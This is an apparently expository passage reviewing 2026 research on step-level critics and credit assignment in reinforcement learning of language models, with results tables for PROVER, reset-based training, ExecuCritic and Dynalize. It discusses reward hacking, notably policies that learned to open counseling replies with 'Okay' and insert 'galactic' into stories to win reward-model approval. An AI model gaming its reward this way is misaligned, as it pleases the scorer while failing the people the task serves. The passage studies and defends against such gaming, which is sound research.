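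Scoring a solution by its lowest step score, rather than by the sum, makes training more sensitive to false marks. If a critic wrongly marks 5% of correct steps, about 64% of flawless 20-step solutions will contain at least one false mark, and that mark will determine the score. In a sum, the other 19 steps outweigh a single false mark.

Xu and colleagues saw no reward hacking in *Stepwise Think-Critique*. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model follows each reasoning step with a short critique and a score of 1 (correct) or 0 (wrong). After training, it marked 23% of steps as wrong, close to the 19% that GPT-5-mini marked, so it hadn't learned to mark every step correct.

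This is weak evidence that step rewards are safe, because the main method doesn't use the scores to reward reasoning. The reasoning reward depends on the final answer, and a separate critique reward depends on whether the last critique judges that answer correctly, so the model gets no extra reward for writing steps that its own critic approves.

Xu and colleagues also tried a version that does reward reasoning with the step scores. It normalizes the scores within a group and sums them over the later steps. If 23% of steps score 0, each approved step is worth about +0.55 and each rejected one −1.83, so adding easy steps could raise the total. The share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 48.4% to 49.6%, while the share solved in eight attempts fell from 67.6% to 67.1%. Xu and colleagues conclude that this version brought no robust gain. The statistics they cite as evidence against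 reward hacking come from the main version.

### Testing a critic's claim with new attempts

When a program can check the final result, researchers can test a critic's judgment by letting the policy continue from different points. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called PROVER. The policies act in a simulated household, shop on a website and answer questions by searching.

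In PROVER, a judge model compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and picks a short segment that may have led to a success. The policy then continues eight times from just before the segment and eight times from just after it. If it succeeds more often from after the segment, the tokens in the segment get extra credit equal to the difference in success rates, so the judge chooses which segment to test but not how much credit it gets.

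On the search task, the test confirmed 58.5% to 72.4% of the segments chosen by four judges, compared with 19.5% of randomly chosen segments. The next table shows average scores on the three tasks. CriticSearch uses the same judge model but turns the judge's verdicts directly into credit.

| Training | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| CriticSearch | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| PROVER, random segments | not tested | 59.7 |
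| PROVER | 59.4 | 64.4 |

The judge and the test both seem necessary. Testing random segments did no better than GRPO, and using the judge's verdicts without testing them did worse than PROVER for both policies. PROVER tests only one segment per group, and only in groups where fewer than half the attempts succeed, so the policy generated just 2% to 17% more text than with GRPO.

PROVER compares how often the policy succeeds before and after a segment, and it rewards helpful segments without penalizing harmful ones. The same test could check a critic's marks. If the policy succeeds as often after a marked step as before it, the program could drop the penalty. But with eight attempts from each point, a step that leaves the true success rate at 50% will look harmful about 40% of the time. The test also measures whether a step changed the outcome, not whether the step was correct. It needs a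 verifiable outcome, so it can't check a date marked as wrong in an essay that has none.

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the harm of misplaced marks by never turning them into penalties. When a solution fails, the policy marks a step as the first error, then samples four new continuations from just before that step. GRPO compares their outcomes and trains the policy only on the new text. A false mark wastes some of these attempts but doesn't directly penalize the marked step.

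On programming problems, about half of the restart points the policy chose came after the point where Claude Opus 4.5 located the failure, so the continuations began with the error already in place. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 16.3% of these cases, compared with 28.7% when the restart point was at or before the failure. Restarting too early is therefore safer than restarting too late, whereas with summed rewards it is safer to mark an error too late.

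When the policy restarted from steps it had located itself, it reached the same pass rates on programming problems two to three times faster than with GRPO. Restarting from random steps did about as well as GRPO, so even imperfect location was useful. Samanta and colleagues also prove that perfect location reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 1/p², where p is the share of points at which a better choice would help substantially. At p = 0.1, that is a hundredfold reduction, but half the locations were too late, so the real reduction is likely to be much smaller.

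### Keeping the critic current

A critic trained before reinforcement learning begins has seen only older mistakes, but the policy's mistakes change during training. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains the critic and the policy together on the same new programs. Tests determine whether each program works, and the critic learns to predict the result and name the type of failure.

The method also limits the critic's influence. For each group of eight programs, it calculates the rank correlation ρ between the critic's scores and the test results. This is 1 if the two agree perfectly on the order and around 0 if they are unrelated. Each program's advantage is then

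A + 0.5 · ρ · S

where A is the ordinary GRPO advantage and S is the critic's normalized score. If the critic is no better than chance on a group, its scores have almost no effect there.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average pass rate on six benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO without a critic | 44.9 |
| ExecuCritic without critic scores in the advantage | 45.2 |
| ExecuCritic with ρ fixed at 1 | 46.0 |
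| ExecuCritic with the critic trained first, then the policy | 46.2 |
| ExecuCritic | 48.3 |

Both safeguards made a clear difference. The correlation between the critic's scores and the test results rose from 0.18 to 0.71 during training, so a fixed level of trust in the critic would have been too high at the start.

The correlation can't be calculated when all eight programs pass or all eight fail, so the safeguard can't check the critic in the groups where GRPO learns nothing and a critic could help most. ExecuCritic also scores whole programs. A span critic could use a similar check by comparing the number of errors it marks in each program with that program's test results, but this would not show whether the marks are in the right places.

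Creative writing and counseling have no tests to compare with. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynalize, a method that instead looks for new exploits during training. It starts with a reward model trained on human preferences. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers, looks for unwanted habits that the reward model seems to favor, and can add one new penalty. A smaller judge checks every answer for the listed habits and subtracts 0.5 for each one it finds. The program removes a penalty when none of the sampled answers trigger it.

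Without these penalties, the policy learned to begin about 60% of its counseling replies with "Okay" and to use the word "galactic" in almost all of its stories, whatever the prompt. The table compares the two training methods by their best and final scores on a separate benchmark for each task.

| Task and training | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
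| Counseling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Dynalize improved the best and final scores, even though its policies received lower rewards from the reward model. Its final scores were still slightly below its best ones, so it may have delayed the decline without stopping it. Dynalize can penalize only habits that the large model identifies and the judge detects. Baldo and colleagues also tried retraining the reward model on the habits they had found, but the policy still learned to exploit the retrained model.

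Dynalize applies its penalties to whole answers. A critic could penalize only the word "Okay" or "galactic", but a story with the same plot as all the others has no single faulty phrase to mark.
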